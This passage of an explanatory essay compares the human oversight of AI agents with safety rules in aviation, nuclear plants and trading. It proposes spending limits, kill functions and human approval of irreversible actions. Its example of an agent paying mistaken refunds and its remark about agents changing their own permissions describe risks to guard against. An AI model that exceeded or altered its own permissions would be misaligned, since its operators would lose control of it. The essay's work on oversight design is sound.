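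The difference in staff matters more. Pilots and reactor operators train for months or years, practise in simulators and do little else. Many AI overseers are office workers who check a system between other duties. Applying the aviation rules to them would be expensive and probably pointless. Their limited training is a reason to demand more of the system's design, as the FDA does for devices that people with little training may use. The AI Act arguably does the opposite by relying on the overseers' awareness and training.

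The hardest difference to overcome is that unfair treatment is harder to recognise than an accident. A derailment is visible and everyone agrees that it is a failure, but an applicant whom a program wrongly rejects may never find out, and people can disagree about whether the rejection was wrong. Safety regulators learned much of what they know from accidents that nobody could ignore, while regulators of unfair treatment have to search for it by comparing results across groups or re-examining a sample of refusals.

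Seeing a hazard does not guarantee that people will learn from it, either. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that people knew about the hazards behind disasters such as Three Mile Island and the *Challenger* explosion beforehand but did not act on them, for social, political and economic reasons. Davis-Besse fits that description, as does Knight Capital, where nobody acted on the warning emails. This lesson applies to AI more easily than rules about screen colours do, because people in an office can ignore a warning just as people in a power plant can.

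### Are AI agents more like trading systems?

Like a trading algorithm, an AI agent that carries out hundreds of steps by itself can act faster than a person can approve each step, and it can usually stop. A programming agent can wait until someone has read the relevant file, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so when the autopilot disengages, a pilot has to take over at once with whatever understanding they have.

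This makes the trading rules a better starting point. Suppose a shop's agent starts paying refunds by mistake, one per second, at an average of £50 each. If a supervisor takes five minutes to notice and stop it, the agent will have paid 300 refunds worth £15,000. An automatic limit of £1,000 a day would have stopped it after 20 seconds, whether or not anyone was watching. The American market access rule prevents customers from controlling the limits their broker sets, and an agent similarly should not be able to change its own permissions.

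AI agents take a wider variety of actions than trading algorithms do. Every order has a price and a size, so a firm can limit both. An agent might send an email, delete a database or sign a contract, and a single action can do serious damage while staying within every numerical limit. Cancelling open orders is also much easier than undoing a week of changes to a company's files.

A sensible arrangement would borrow from more than one regime, using automatic limits and a kill function for frequent, small actions and requiring a person to approve rare, irreversible ones. That person needs a display that shows what the system has done, not just what command it received. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked such a display.
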